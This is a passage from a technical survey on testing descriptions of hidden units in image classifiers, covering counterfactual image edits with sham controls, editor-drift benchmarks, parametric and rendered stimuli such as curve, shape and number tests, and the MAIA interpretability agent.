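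This method was applied to units that earlier work had labelled "spurious", meaning that they respond to context instead of the class object. Raising the activation of a unit linked to the class "fiddler crab" made the sandy background more prominent, and lowering it removed the sand. For a unit linked to "prairie chicken", the same procedure strengthened or removed dry grass. The animals barely changed, but the classifier's confidence in their class changed greatly. An older method, which directly maximised the activation of the same units, reached higher activations but produced mostly artificial patterns, which usually lowered the classifier's confidence in the class.

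A related experiment changed a direction in the network's features instead of a single unit. The researchers took photographs of a fireboat and an alligator and increased the strength of a direction associated with "great white shark". The surface of the water changed, and the classifier labelled both pictures as great white sharks, although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark appeared.

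These pictures are a good source of hypotheses, but the procedure differs from a test in three ways. First, the search keeps adjusting the image until the activation changes. A request to remove the sand, by contrast, could leave the activation unchanged, which would count against the description "sand". Second, a person names the change afterwards, and "sand" is only one interpretation of an edit that may have altered colour, grain and brightness together. Third, the mask restricts which parts of the image can change. Because it protects the crab, the method can't show that the unit also responds to claws.

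The paper's figures show the effect of the mask. For eight units, the researchers made heatmaps of where the activation came from in the altered images and measured how much of it came from outside the object.

| Type of unit | Number of units | Share of heatmap outside the object |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as responding to context | 4 | 0.77–0.86 |
| Labelled as responding to the object | 4 | 0.31–0.50 |

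The two groups separate clearly, which supports the earlier labels. But even for units that respond to the object, up to half of the heatmap lay in the background. *DiG-IN* notes that this share naturally rises when the optimiser has to activate the unit without changing the object. The method can also fail if the segmentation mask is wrong, or if 20 optimisation steps are too few to change the activation while preserving the scene.

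A sound way to combine the two approaches is to use the optimiser to find a candidate concept, such as "sand", and then use a different editor to remove sand from new photographs, with a sham edit for comparison.

### Inserting a pattern

The reverse test, insertion, adds a pattern to an image that lacks it. Insertion can also reveal patterns that suppress a unit. Top-activating images can't show these patterns because they contain little of whatever suppresses the unit. Hesse and colleagues say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. For example, a unit that helps recognise Irish setters might respond to a setter's snout and be inhibited by the snout of another breed.

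To measure this in three ImageNet classifiers, they took the 100 images that most activated each unit in the last layer before the classifier's output. They pasted a square of 48 by 48 pixels, about 5% of a standard-size image, into a random corner of each image. The square was a random patch, a patch that strongly activated the unit, or one that activated it least. The random patch serves the same purpose as a sham edit because it adds the same hard edges.

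| Model | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In VGG19, the least activating patch lowered the average activation by 1.74 more than the random patch did. Such a large effect from a small square in a corner suggests that inhibition is common. The random patch lowered activations by about a tenth in both convolutional networks, a drop researchers should expect from disturbing top-activating images.

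The most activating patch lowered the vision transformer's average from −0.14 to −0.17, but a random patch lowered it to −0.18, so the pattern itself had a slight positive effect or none. Without the random patch as a control, the pattern would have seemed to inhibit the units. The least activating patch differed from the random patch by only 0.06, so the evidence for inhibition is weaker than in VGG19.

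Hesse and colleagues used the same test on Mu and Andreas's logical formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". For units with a "NOT" in their formula, they inserted the negated concept. In VGG19, activation was 2.51 with the concept and 2.53 with a random patch. In ResNet-50, it was 0.15 with either. The "NOT" therefore means that the unit and the concept fail to overlap in a dataset, not that the concept suppresses the unit.

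The method chose its patches by their effect on the unit, so, like *DiG-IN*, it finds candidate patterns rather than testing a description written in advance. A pasted square is also a crude way to add a concept. Hesse and colleagues suggest generated counterfactuals as a more realistic alternative. A researcher could use an instruction-based editor to add a second dog to the scene at a natural size and in matching light, and use an inserted cat or bush as the control.

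### Edited pairs for 260 concepts

In *From Activation to Specificity*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) automated the paired design on a much larger scale to look for brain regions that respond to each of 260 visual concepts. A brain scanner measures activity in small volumes of tissue called voxels. Their system, BrainTRACE, feeds images to a network that predicts each voxel's response, so in practice the system measures the outputs of a vision model.

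BrainTRACE uses FLUX.2 to generate pictures of each concept. For 70 of these pictures, a language model proposes ten small edits each to remove the concept, such as replacing a human face with an animal's. FLUX.2 makes the edits, and a vision-language model checks that the concept is gone. This yields roughly 400 to 500 edited images per concept. The system also generates near misses. For "person surfing", these include a beach and a man fishing.

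BrainTRACE takes the voxel's response to each original picture and subtracts its response to the "hardest" edit, the one that leaves the voxel most active. This strict scoring prevents a voxel that responds to water from being mistaken for a surfing voxel just because nine of the ten edits also remove the water. However, an incomplete removal will often be the hardest edit, so a single failure that the checker misses can distort the score for that picture.

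Golbari and colleagues applied this test to regions that an earlier method, MindSimulator, had identified by strong responses alone, and about 70% failed. The region for surfing, for example, probably responded to water, people or body posture. When BrainTRACE chose its own regions using the stricter scores, the failure rate on separate test images fell to 23% in the one person they analysed for this comparison.

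The edits probably didn't cause most of those failures. The pass mark uses the average of two scores, one from the edits and one from the near misses. Over the 50 best concepts for MindSimulator, the average score was 0.23 on the edits but −0.44 on generated near misses. A region could respond less after an edit and still respond more to the strongest near misses than to the concept. Both kinds of image are useful, because an edit controls the background closely, while a near miss can reveal a trigger that appears in none of the original pictures.

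For its comparison with measured brain responses, the study used existing photographs of the concepts and of related concepts. Nobody viewed the edited pictures in a scanner, so the results for edited pairs depend entirely on the network's predictions.

### How well editors preserve the rest

*SR-Edit* (2026) reports how much editors change outside the region they should edit. It uses 578 images from PIE-Bench, a benchmark in which that region is marked by hand. For identical images, structural similarity is 1 and LPIPS, a learned measure of visual distance, is 0.

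| Editor | Structural similarity outside the region | Visual distance outside the region |
|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| InstructPix2Pix with SR-Edit | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit 2511 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit 2511 with SR-Edit | 0.94 | 0.05 |

By either measure, Qwen-Image-Edit 2511, which Zaigrajew and colleagues used, causes about half as much unintended change as InstructPix2Pix, an early instruction-based editor. SR-Edit reduces unintended change further by comparing a provisional edit with the original to find the region that really changed, then steering everything else back towards the original. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) also limits where Qwen-Image-Edit makes changes, which raised Qwen-Image-Edit's consistency score by 5.27 points for objects that should have stayed the same and by 3.18 for the background.

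A no-op edit asks for no change, so any damage to the image comes from the editor itself. In *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran ten no-op edits, feeding each result into the next. The table averages their results over three categories of photograph.

| Editor | Structural similarity after ten rounds | Visual distance after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 Klein | 0.76 | 0.40 |
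| Seedream 4.0 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Qwen Image 2.0 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| SD3-UE | 0.02 | 0.88 |

One edit damages a photograph far less than ten do, but the table is a good reason to start each edit from the original rather than remove the leash, the dog and the lawn in turn from the same copy.

Like Stable Diffusion, these editors work on a compressed version of the picture. Wang and colleagues found that compressing and expanding the picture added a fairly stable error, while the diffusion model caused most of the gradual drift in tone, colour and overall structure. A sham edit therefore has to include the diffusion step, because compressing and expanding alone would miss much of what a real edit does.

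*Déjà-VAE* (2026) includes another check, in which an editor makes a change and then undoes it. With an unmodified editor, an automatic evaluation confirmed both steps in 89.0% of cases. To test a unit this way, the editor would remove the dog from the image and then put one back. If the unit's activation falls and then recovers, general damage from editing is unlikely to explain the fall, because the restored image has been through the editor twice. An incomplete recovery proves little, because the new dog may differ from the old one.

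None of these measures shows how much a particular unit will react. A faint colour shift over the whole picture may have no effect on a dog unit but a strong effect on a unit that detects warm light, so a good preservation score can't replace measuring the same unit's response to a sham edit.

### Checking the edits

Researchers can reject many bad edits automatically. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* discards a pair of original and edited images if more than 20% of the pixels changed, or if less than half of the changed area overlaps the object meant to be removed. Of the candidate images, 35.5% from one dataset and 41.1% from another passed all the filters. Three people then judged 60 of the surviving pairs, and in 93.3% of their judgments the editor had removed the right object.

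Such strict filtering changes the sample. The pipeline selects small, removable objects and rejects large changes, so the unit would never be tested on a dog that fills the frame. Results from the remaining pairs apply to small, well-separated dogs. Experiment reports should give the rejection rate.

*SatEdit* (Talha and Amer, 2026) measures leakage, which is the change outside the target region divided by the change inside it. A low value means that the edit mostly stayed within the target region. Leakage doesn't measure whether the object is gone, though, and some automatic measures of removal often miss leftovers. *PROVE* (2026) tested this by pasting parts of the original object back into clean results. One measure still reliably ranked the clean image higher when 30% of the object was restored, while two others made many more mistakes.

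Separate classifiers can check for changes in content that pixel measures miss. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) used classifiers to judge whether two retinal photographs show the same eye and whether the patient's apparent sex has changed. Even minor edits could destroy these features. For two of the three editing methods tested, a gentler setting preserved them better with little loss of realism or editing success. For the dog unit, a researcher could run detectors for people, leashes and grass on both versions and discard pairs in which any of these had changed.

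### When the activation stays the same

If removing the dog has no effect beyond that of the sham edit, the obvious conclusion is that the unit doesn't need a dog. There are several other possibilities:

- The dog is still partly there, as a tail, a shadow or a reflection.
- The editor replaced it with something else that activates the unit, such as a fur rug.
- The picture contains another trigger, like the cars that keep a "dog or car" unit active.
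- The edit removed an inhibiting pattern along with the dog, and the two effects cancelled out.
- The unit was barely active in the original, so its activation had no room to fall.

Inspecting the pictures deals with the first two problems, and editing photographs with different backgrounds helps with the next two. The last is easy to avoid by choosing photographs on which the unit is active. It is a bigger problem in insertion tests because many networks set negative values to zero, so a pattern that inhibits an inactive unit has no visible effect. Hesse and colleagues therefore search for inhibiting patterns using the value before this step.

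A null result also needs a margin of error. Suppose removing the dog lowers activation by an average of 0.1 more than the sham edit does, and this difference has a standard deviation of 2 across photographs. With 20 photographs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 1.0. If the original activation was 8.0, the experiment rules out an average effect larger than about an eighth of that activation. With five photographs, the interval runs from −2.4 to 2.6, and the dog could still account for almost a third of the activation.

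### Concepts that can't be removed alone

Removing an attribute of an object, such as a dog's coat, is harder than removing the whole object because it changes the object's other features. If a unit has the description "short dense coat", removing the coat produces a bald dog with a different colour and outline, and perhaps one that no longer looks like the same breed. Replacing the coat with a long curly one is a better edit, but it only tests whether the unit responds more strongly to one coat than another, not whether its response depends on fur at all.

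Colour is easier to replace. In an additional experiment, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* used the editor to recolour one compact object while keeping its shape and position, and formed 122 matched pairs from each dataset. One could test a unit that responds to yellow taxis in the same way, by recolouring the taxi blue.

Changing the lighting alters nearly every pixel, so no part of the image stays fixed for comparison. The preservation figures above don't cover this case, because *SR-Edit* excluded changes of style and viewpoint that it couldn't confine to one region. *GEditBench v2* (2026), another editing benchmark, counts lighting changes outside the target as errors, although here they would be the purpose of the edit. BrainTRACE's remaining false positives often involved similarly broad properties, such as sky, reflection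 and lighting contrast, and in many of these cases the system had failed to generate related images without the property.

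## Rendered scenes and parametric images

A renderer can change the lighting in a scene and nothing else, whereas an image-editing model asked to change the lighting in a photograph of a dog may also change the dog. Simpler programs give the same control over flat drawings, such as a curve with a chosen angle and radius. Both types of image are parametric, meaning that the experimenter sets their properties by number, so the experimenter does not need to check whether a generator followed its prompt.

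### Tuning curves

A tuning curve plots a unit's activation against one controlled property of the image. Neuroscientists use such curves to study real neurons, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* applies them to units that respond where fine detail meets coarse detail. For the dog unit, an experimenter could measure the effect of the direction the dog faces:

1. Fix the dog model, coat, lawn, camera and light.
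2. Render the dog facing the camera, then turn it in ten-degree steps through a full circle, which gives 36 images.
3. Record the unit's activation for each image and plot it against the angle.
4. Repeat with other dogs, backgrounds and lighting to find out whether the curve keeps its shape.

Suppose the activation is 9 when the dog faces the camera, 4.5 when it has turned 40 degrees either way, and about zero beyond 80 degrees. "Dog" is then too broad, and "dog facing the camera" fits better. A flat curve would mean that the dog's direction makes no difference, at least in that scene.

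The same image always produces the same activation, so the measurements contain no random noise. But all 36 images show one dog, and without step 4 the result might apply only to that dog. With images ten degrees apart, a unit that responds only between 43 and 47 degrees would look inactive.

### Factorial designs

Varying one property at a time can miss a unit that responds to a combination. A factorial design avoids this by rendering every combination of two or more properties. The smallest version has two shapes and two backgrounds, so it needs four images. Here are the activations of two imaginary units:

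| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 8 | 8 |
| Dog on a sofa | 6 | 2 |
| Cat on a lawn | 3 | 2 |
| Cat on a sofa | 1 | 2 |
| Main effect of shape | 5 | 3 |
| Main effect of background | 2 | 3 |
| Interaction | 0 | 6 |

The main effect of shape is the average for the dogs minus the average for the cats. For unit A, that is (8 + 6)/2 − (3 + 1)/2 = 5. The main effect of background is the average for the lawns minus the average for the sofas. The interaction is the effect of the lawn on dogs minus its effect on cats, which is (8 − 6) − (3 − 1) = 0 for unit A and (8 − 2) − (2 − 2) = 6 for unit B.

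Unit A responds to dogs and, separately and more weakly, to lawns. Unit B responds only to a dog on a lawn, much as the artificial "dog|leash" unit responds only when both of its concepts are present. Unit B's two main effects alone would suggest that it responds moderately to dogs and moderately to lawns, although neither raises its activation without the other.

An interaction can also come from the network setting negative values to zero. Suppose a unit starts at −4, then adds 6 for a dog and 6 for a lawn. The sums are 8 with both, 2 with either alone and −4 with neither, so the interaction is zero. Once the −4 becomes 0, the interaction is (8 − 2) − (2 − 0) = 4. Measuring the unit before this step distinguishes a true preference for the combination from a sum whose negative values are set to zero.

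Each added property multiplies the number of images needed. Covering every combination of ten angles, ten sizes, ten light levels and ten backgrounds takes 10,000 images. Rendering is often fast enough to make this practical. Images from *PUG* (2023), a family of scenes built with the video-game engine Unreal, take about one second each to render on one graphics processor, so 10,000 would take just under three hours.

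### Curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) uses parametric drawings to test units that seem to respond to curves, mainly ten units in one layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. The researchers drew curves at many orientations and curvatures and recorded each unit's activation for every combination. Each unit's activation was highest at one orientation and fell as the curve turned away from it. The best drawings raised activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs.

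Sharply bent curves activated the units over a wider range of orientations than gentle ones did, because a sharper bend includes more of the orientations that a unit might prefer. At the extremes, a straight line contains no curve orientation, while a circle contains all of them. The responses were less orderly at a fine scale, where barely visible changes in the drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations. A coarser set of drawings would have hidden these shifts.

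The researchers used angles to test shapes that were similar to curves but not curved. A unit responded to an angle if one of the angle's sides lined up with the unit's preferred curve, and most strongly if the whole angle resembled that curve. When the researchers rounded off the corner in stages, the strongest activation rose at each stage. The units therefore prefer curves, but angles and even straight edges also activate them weakly. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

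Cammarata and colleagues also checked one of the units on photographs. One researcher sorted more than 800 image crops by hand without seeing the unit's activations. The crops that activated the unit most strongly showed curves like the ones it preferred in the drawings. Across the whole dataset, the unit was active in only 11% of cases and usually weakly, so the researchers weighted each case by its activation and found that clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output. This is a rough estimate of the unit's coverage, because a closer analysis found faint curves among the rest that the labeller had missed.

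For a unit in the next layer, the drawings alone would have been misleading. The unit responded to upward-facing curves and, for no clear reason, to curves in two other orientations. Its photographs showed the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues conclude that it is better described as a detector of tilted circles, which the drawings of single curves did not include.

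A fixed set of drawings also makes it easy to compare different kinds of unit. The ten original curve detectors left gaps in the range of orientations they covered. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) tested features found by sparse autoencoders on the same kind of drawings, and some preferred orientations inside those gaps. *Curve Circuits* (2021) applied the test to units that researchers wired by hand to detect curves. These responded much like the learned units across a range of radii and orientations.

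### Shape tuning in AlexNet

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, tested far more units on a wider range of shapes. They took 51 simple closed outlines from earlier experiments on monkeys and showed each at up to eight rotations, which gave 362 white shapes on a black background. They recorded the responses of all 22,096 distinct units in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier.

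Their description of a unit is a formula instead of a phrase. It states how strongly the unit should respond to a piece of outline with curvature c, located at angle a from the shape's centre:

response = k · exp(−(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(a − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²)

Here μ_c and μ_a are the preferred curvature and angle, σ_c and σ_a are the widths of the two tuning curves, and k sets the scale. Multiplying the curves means that a sharp point on the wrong side of the shape has little effect.

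The formula fitted many units well. For unit 113 in the second convolutional layer, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the measured responses. The fitted values described a sharp point at the upper left, and the eight shapes that activated the unit most all had one. Two controls suggest that the formula's flexibility alone does not explain such fits. When the researchers shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of units had a correlation below 0.07. In an untrained copy of the network, only about 14% of units exceeded 0.5, and none reached the highest correlations in the trained network.

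Even so, "sharp point at the upper left" was a poor description of unit 113. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, the unit still responded strongly overall, but the ranking of shapes by response was almost unrelated to the original ranking. The photographs that activated it most contained lines at one slope, whether or not the lines were part of an object's outline. Shapes with a point at the upper left have long edges at that slope, which explains the good fit. Pospisil and colleagues discovered this only by moving the shapes and also looking at photographs.

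Units in the third to fifth convolutional layers matched their formulas better. One responded to the lower edges of light objects, especially dogs' paws, and another to upward points such as wolves' ears and steeples. In the last layers, units kept their preferences when the shapes moved, but the shapes activated them only weakly. For the ten units per layer that came closest to the researchers' criteria, the best photograph produced about twice the response of the best shape in the second to fourth layers, four to five times in the sixth and seventh, and more than eight times in the last. Pospisil and colleagues suggest that the late units combine outline with texture, colour and other properties that plain white shapes lack. A tuning curve measured with such shapes can therefore be accurate but describe only a small part of a late unit's behaviour.

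### Units tuned to number

Number is difficult to isolate because dot size and total area can't both stay constant as the number of dots changes. Ten dots cover twice the area of five dots of the same size, so keeping the total area fixed means shrinking the dots as their number grows. One condition of *NumerosityVLM* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images and text, does this.

*Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network* (Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder, 2019) used three sets of images. One had dots of random size and spacing, one kept total area and density constant, and one used varied shapes inside an outer boundary of constant area. Each set had seven images for each of 16 numbers from 1 to 30, for a total of 336 images. The network had learned only to classify photographs of objects.

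They examined the 37,632 units of the last convolutional layer, counting each position in a channel's map separately. They used a two-way analysis of variance to test whether each unit's activation depended on the number of dots, the image set or the interaction between them. They classed a unit as number-selective if the effect of number was significant at the 0.01 level and the other two effects were not, and 3,601 units (9.6%) met this criterion. These units' tuning curves peaked at a preferred number and fell off on either side, like those of neurons in monkeys. A small additional network that received only these units' activations classified pairs of new images as having the same or different numbers of dots with 81% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

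In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) repeated the test with more images per combination and with other networks. In the table, "network trained on number" means a network they trained to name the number of dots.

| Network | Images per combination | Units passing |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on objects (result of Nasr and colleagues) | 7 | 9.6% |
| Trained on objects | 20 | About 2% |
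| Trained on objects | 80 | 0% |
| Untrained | 7 | 12.8% |
| Trained on number, dots as in training | 100 | About 60% |
| Trained on number, dot sizes 50% more varied | 100 | 0% |

Zhang and Wu conclude that the object-recognition network has no number units and that the original result came from using too few images. The figures support a narrower conclusion. If the assumptions of the test hold, a unit whose responses are only noise will pass about 1% of the time (0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99), however many images there are. Such flukes can't account for all of the 9.6%, so removing them can't bring the share down to zero. Most of the fall must come from units failing the rule's other requirement, that the image set have no significant effect.

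That half of the test gets harder to pass as images are added. Suppose a unit's average activation differs between two of the image sets by 0.15 standard deviations. With seven images per combination, each set has 112 images and the standard error is about 0.13, so the difference isn't significant and the unit can pass. With 80 per combination, each set has 1,280 images, the standard error is about 0.04, and the same unit fails. So the object-recognition network probably has units that respond to number but also to size, density or shape. Reporting the size of each effect would be more informative than a yes-or-no rule that treats a non-significant result as proof of no effect.

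The last two rows of the table show that the rule can be satisfied, since units in the network trained on number passed with plenty of data. They stopped passing when the dots varied more in size than those in training, and the network's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2%. This is a more general warning, because tests with the original dots had not revealed that these units depended on a familiar range of sizes.

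*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) again found number-selective units in both untrained and trained versions of AlexNet, so a description such as "responds to seven objects" may not reflect something the network has learned. These units made up 7.7% of the untrained network and 5.7% of the trained one. Training sharpened their tuning, but a simple readout from the whole layer identified which of two images had more dots with similar accuracy before training (84.5%) and after (85.4%).

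The trained and untrained networks differed when a second property conflicted with number. Cho and colleagues used images of black and white dots and varied both the total number of dots and the share that were white. In the test pairs, the image with the larger share of white dots had fewer white dots, and the readout had to pick that image. Accuracy was 49.9% for the untrained network, which is chance, and 60.6% for the trained one. Comparing the share of number-selective units had not shown this advantage.

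Two other results bear on whether number tuning matters outside dot images. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder (2021) removed the units that preferred empty images. The network became worse specifically at judging zero, which suggests that it uses those units. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* replaced the dots with realistic scenes and found that number coding across groups of units depended on training for these scenes.

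### Three-dimensional scenes

Curves and dots are too simple to test a description such as "dog", but three-dimensional rendering can show whole objects. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) turned and moved rendered objects to test a classifier. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) is a general tool for this kind of test, and *PUG* supplies ready-made sets of rendered images. All three tested whole models, whereas the studies of curves, shapes and dots measured single units.

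| Study | Images | Network | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata and colleagues | Drawn curves and angles | InceptionV1 | Unit activations |
| Pospisil and colleagues | 362 white shapes | AlexNet | Unit activations |
| Nasr and colleagues | 336 dot images | Their own classifier | Unit activations |
| Alcorn and colleagues | 30 rendered objects | Inception-v3 | Predicted class |
| Leclerc and colleagues | 16 rendered objects | ResNet-18 | Predicted class |
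| *PUG* | 70 rendered animals | ResNet-50 and nine image-text models | Accuracy and whole-image vectors |

Alcorn and colleagues rendered vehicles and street objects on a plain background. In ordinary views, Inception-v3 named 83% of the images correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs. When they chose positions and rotations at random, the classifier was right only 3.09% of the time for the median object. Changing the lighting made little difference, but turning an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could change a correct answer to a wrong one.

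The 3% figure gives equal weight to views that photographers rarely take, such as a distant bus lying on its roof, so it is a poor guide to accuracy on typical photographs. Testing a "school bus" unit on only a few ordinary views could give the description high sufficiency even if the unit doesn't respond to most other views.

Leclerc and colleagues used their tool to test zoom and background together. Their ResNet-18 usually recognised an orange at twice the normal zoom, but failed at that zoom in front of one sunlit mountain scene. Separate tests of zoom and background could easily have missed this interaction. They also replaced the surfaces of objects with animal skins, which cut accuracy on previously correct images by 90–95%. The classifier's answers usually matched the skin instead of the shape. The same swap could show whether a "dog" unit responds to the shape of a dog or to its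 fur.

The researchers also observed that the classifier did worse on a coffee mug when the inside was visible. Mugs in the training photographs usually contained coffee, so the researchers filled the rendered mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The predicted class stayed the same across all mixtures in only 20.7% of viewpoints, and "coffee mug" was most likely when the mug held coffee. One person went from the idea to the result in less than a day.

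*PUG* includes a full factorial set of animals. It combines 70 animal models, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 surface textures and 4 camera positions:

70 × 64 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 215,040 images

*PUG* contrasts this with image generators, which sometimes ignore part of a prompt. Because the animal model is the same in every scene, a classifier that recognises the elephant on a road but not in a museum must be reacting to the background. A ResNet-50 trained on images with 50 of the backgrounds reached 80% accuracy on images with the other 14, compared with more than 99% on its training images.

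The images could also be used to test individual units, not only whole models. An experimenter could run all 215,040 images through a network, record one hidden unit, and measure how much of the variation in its activation comes from the animal, the background, the other three properties and their combinations. If the unit's description is "elephant", it should activate strongly on elephant images at every size and on every background. A large effect of background would count against the description, and a large interaction between animal and background would show which backgrounds the unit's response to elephants depends on.

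### Textures, object libraries and fixed properties

Rendered objects can look unrealistic in ways that affect the result. To measure this, Leclerc and colleagues built a virtual copy of a real room and real objects. For each object, they picked five renders that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, then recreated and photographed each scene. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both. Since half of the chosen renders were correct, agreement would have been about 50% if the results on renders and photographs were unrelated. Agreement tended to be lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, whose reflections are hard to model. These figures cover only the classifier's final answers, so a unit that detects shiny surfaces could still respond quite differently to the render and the photograph.

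A small object library is a bigger problem for descriptions, because one 3D model has to represent a whole category. Leclerc and colleagues rendered each of their objects in an easy pose on a white background and compared the classifier's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same class.

| Object | Accuracy on renders | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 100% | 66% |
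| Lemon | 100% | 76% |
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84% |
| Mug | 13.4% | 42% |

Bowls vary more in appearance than baseballs do, and this bowl was apparently unusual for the classifier. If a "bowl" unit failed to respond to it, the experimenter should suspect the 3D model before rejecting the description. Rendering ten different bowls might help test the description, but rendering this one from a thousand more angles wouldn't.

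These images give exact control only over the properties that the experimenter chose to vary. Pospisil and colleagues showed only white shapes on black, and they expect that black shapes on white would have revealed more units that prefer dark objects. Alcorn and colleagues left out backgrounds to keep them from influencing the answer, so their results can't show how pose and background interact. Similarly, if a unit responds to a dog only when it wears a leash, tuning curves measured with leashless dogs won't reveal this.

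Top-activating photographs are a good source of properties to vary. If most of them show a dog on grass, in daylight, with its mouth open, each of those details can become a setting in the renderer. Two values per setting are enough for a first pass, so rendering every combination of eight settings takes only 2⁸ = 256 images for each dog model. The experimenter can then measure full tuning curves for the few settings that affect the neuron's response, and check those curves on a second set of dog models.

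## Agents that design and run the experiments

In the tests described so far, a person or a fixed program decides which images to make. With an interpretability agent, a language model decides. The model examines a unit's activations, writes a program for the next experiment, reads the results and repeats the process until it settles on a description. An agent can follow up on an odd result that a fixed loop such as LINE would ignore, but it can also misread a result or stop too early.

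### One unit, step by step

Rott Shaham and colleagues built their agent, MAIA, on GPT-4V, a language model that can also read images. MAIA writes short Python programs that call these tools:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Top photographs | Returns the 15 ImageNet validation images that activate the unit most |
| Image generator | Makes pictures from MAIA's prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
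| Image editor | Generates a picture from a prompt, then changes it with InstructPix2Pix |
| Describer | Asks a fresh copy of GPT-4V what is in some images, or what they share |
| Log | Keeps results for later rounds |

For every image it tests, MAIA receives the unit's activation and a copy of the image with the most active regions highlighted.

Suppose MAIA has to describe the artificial "dog|leash" unit. An investigation could go like this (the activations are invented):

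1. MAIA requests the top-activating photographs. All 15 show dogs on leashes, mostly in streets, with activations of about 0.7.
2. It lists four hypotheses: "dog", "leash", "dog on a leash" and "animal in a street".
3. It generates a dog on a sofa (0), a leash on a hook (0), a dog on a leash in a street (0.7) and a dog on a leash in a kitchen (0.7). Only "dog on a leash" fits all four results.
4. It generates another dog on a leash and edits two copies. Replacing the leash with a scarf lowers the activation from 0.7 to 0, and so does replacing the dog with a cat.
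5. It returns the description "dog on a leash".

The reasoning depends on the pictures matching MAIA's prompts. If the generator had put a leash on the sofa dog, step 3 would not have ruled out "dog". The describer can catch such errors because it isn't told which hypothesis MAIA is testing. Rott Shaham and colleagues observed that MAIA uses the describer mainly when earlier hypotheses have failed or the images are complex.

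MAIA's editor always starts from a newly generated picture, so its edits test necessity on generated images rather than on the photographs that originally activated the unit.

### Predicting which images activate the unit

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 units from each of three models and compared its descriptions with MILAN's. Eight interpretability researchers also described a quarter of the units using the same tools as MAIA. They typically needed seven rounds of experiments per unit, and as many as 39 for the hardest.

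The scoring tests whether a description predicts the unit's response to new images:

1. GPT-4 reads each description and writes seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for neutral images. With three descriptions per unit, this makes 42 prompts.
2. Another copy of GPT-4 picks, for each description, the seven prompts from this pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it worst.
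3. An image generator draws the pictures, and the researchers measure the unit's activation on each.

A good description should have a high average on its positive images and a low one on its neutral images. Each table cell gives the positive average, then the neutral one. The DINO row shows averages of the paper's results for individual layers, because some of the overall averages printed in the paper don't match those results.

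| Model | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 / 1.42 | 3.50 / 1.33 | 4.15 / 1.34 |
| DINO (vision transformer) | 1.03 / −0.32 | 1.93 / −0.22 | 2.75 / −0.55 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 2.79 / 1.74 | 3.41 / 1.75 | 3.29 / 1.89 |

MAIA beats MILAN in all three models. Rott Shaham and colleagues describe MAIA as often on par with the experts, which is true for CLIP but overstated for the other two. The experts labelled only a quarter of the units, so part of the difference between them and MAIA could come from the sample.

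The results also differed widely between layers, which the overall averages don't show. In the last block of ResNet-152, the average activation for positive images was 7.10 with MAIA's descriptions, 5.41 with MILAN's and 7.89 with the experts'. In the third block, MAIA and MILAN both averaged 1.28, while the experts reached 2.59. None of the three sets of descriptions worked in the second block, where positive images activated the units about as much as neutral ones did, and slightly less in the experts' case.

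This is mostly a test of sufficiency, so, like CoSy, it can give a high score to a description that is too narrow. The neutral images rarely expose a description that is too broad, because they show unrelated things such as a red bus or a field of flowers.

The shared pool can also let a vague description score as well as a better one. If MILAN describes a dog unit as "animal" and MAIA describes it as "dog", GPT-4 may match "animal" with the dog prompts that came from MAIA's description. The pool is also based only on the three descriptions, so if a unit responds to dogs and cars but all three mention only dogs, the test images may not include any cars.

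### Units with a known answer

No one knows the correct description of most hidden units, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also tested MAIA on 85 artificial ones. They took the concepts these units respond to from a collection of human descriptions of real units. The published list has 88 entries: 45 units that respond to one concept, 24 that respond to either of two, and 19 that respond to one concept only when another is present.

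Each artificial unit uses Grounding DINO, a model that detects objects named in a text prompt. The model's confidence score becomes the unit's activation, and a second model, SAM, traces the object's outline to produce the highlighted image. An either-or unit checks for two concepts and averages their confidence scores if it detects both. A conditional unit such as "dog|leash" returns the confidence score for the dog only if it also detects a leash.

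Human judges saw the true rule and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched the rule better.

| Comparison | Share of choices for the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA or MILAN | 0.73 |
| MAIA or human experts | 0.53 |
| Human experts or MILAN | 0.83 |

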